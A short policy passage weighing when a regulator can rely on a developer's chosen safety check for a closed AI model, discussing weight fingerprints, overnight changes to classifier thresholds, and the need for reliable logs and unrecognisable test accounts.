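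Ease of inspection could reverse the choice for closed models. A regulator can test a model's weights, record a digital fingerprint of them and, if it has access to the developer's servers, later confirm that the same model is in use. It needs a new fingerprint only when the weights change. A developer can change a classifier's threshold overnight without changing the model's weights, so the regulator needs reliable logs and test accounts that the company cannot recognise. If it has both, it can let the developer choose the most effective check and hold the developer to the result. Otherwise, it has little way to tell whether the check works as promised, and a training fix that it can test itself would be the better requirement.
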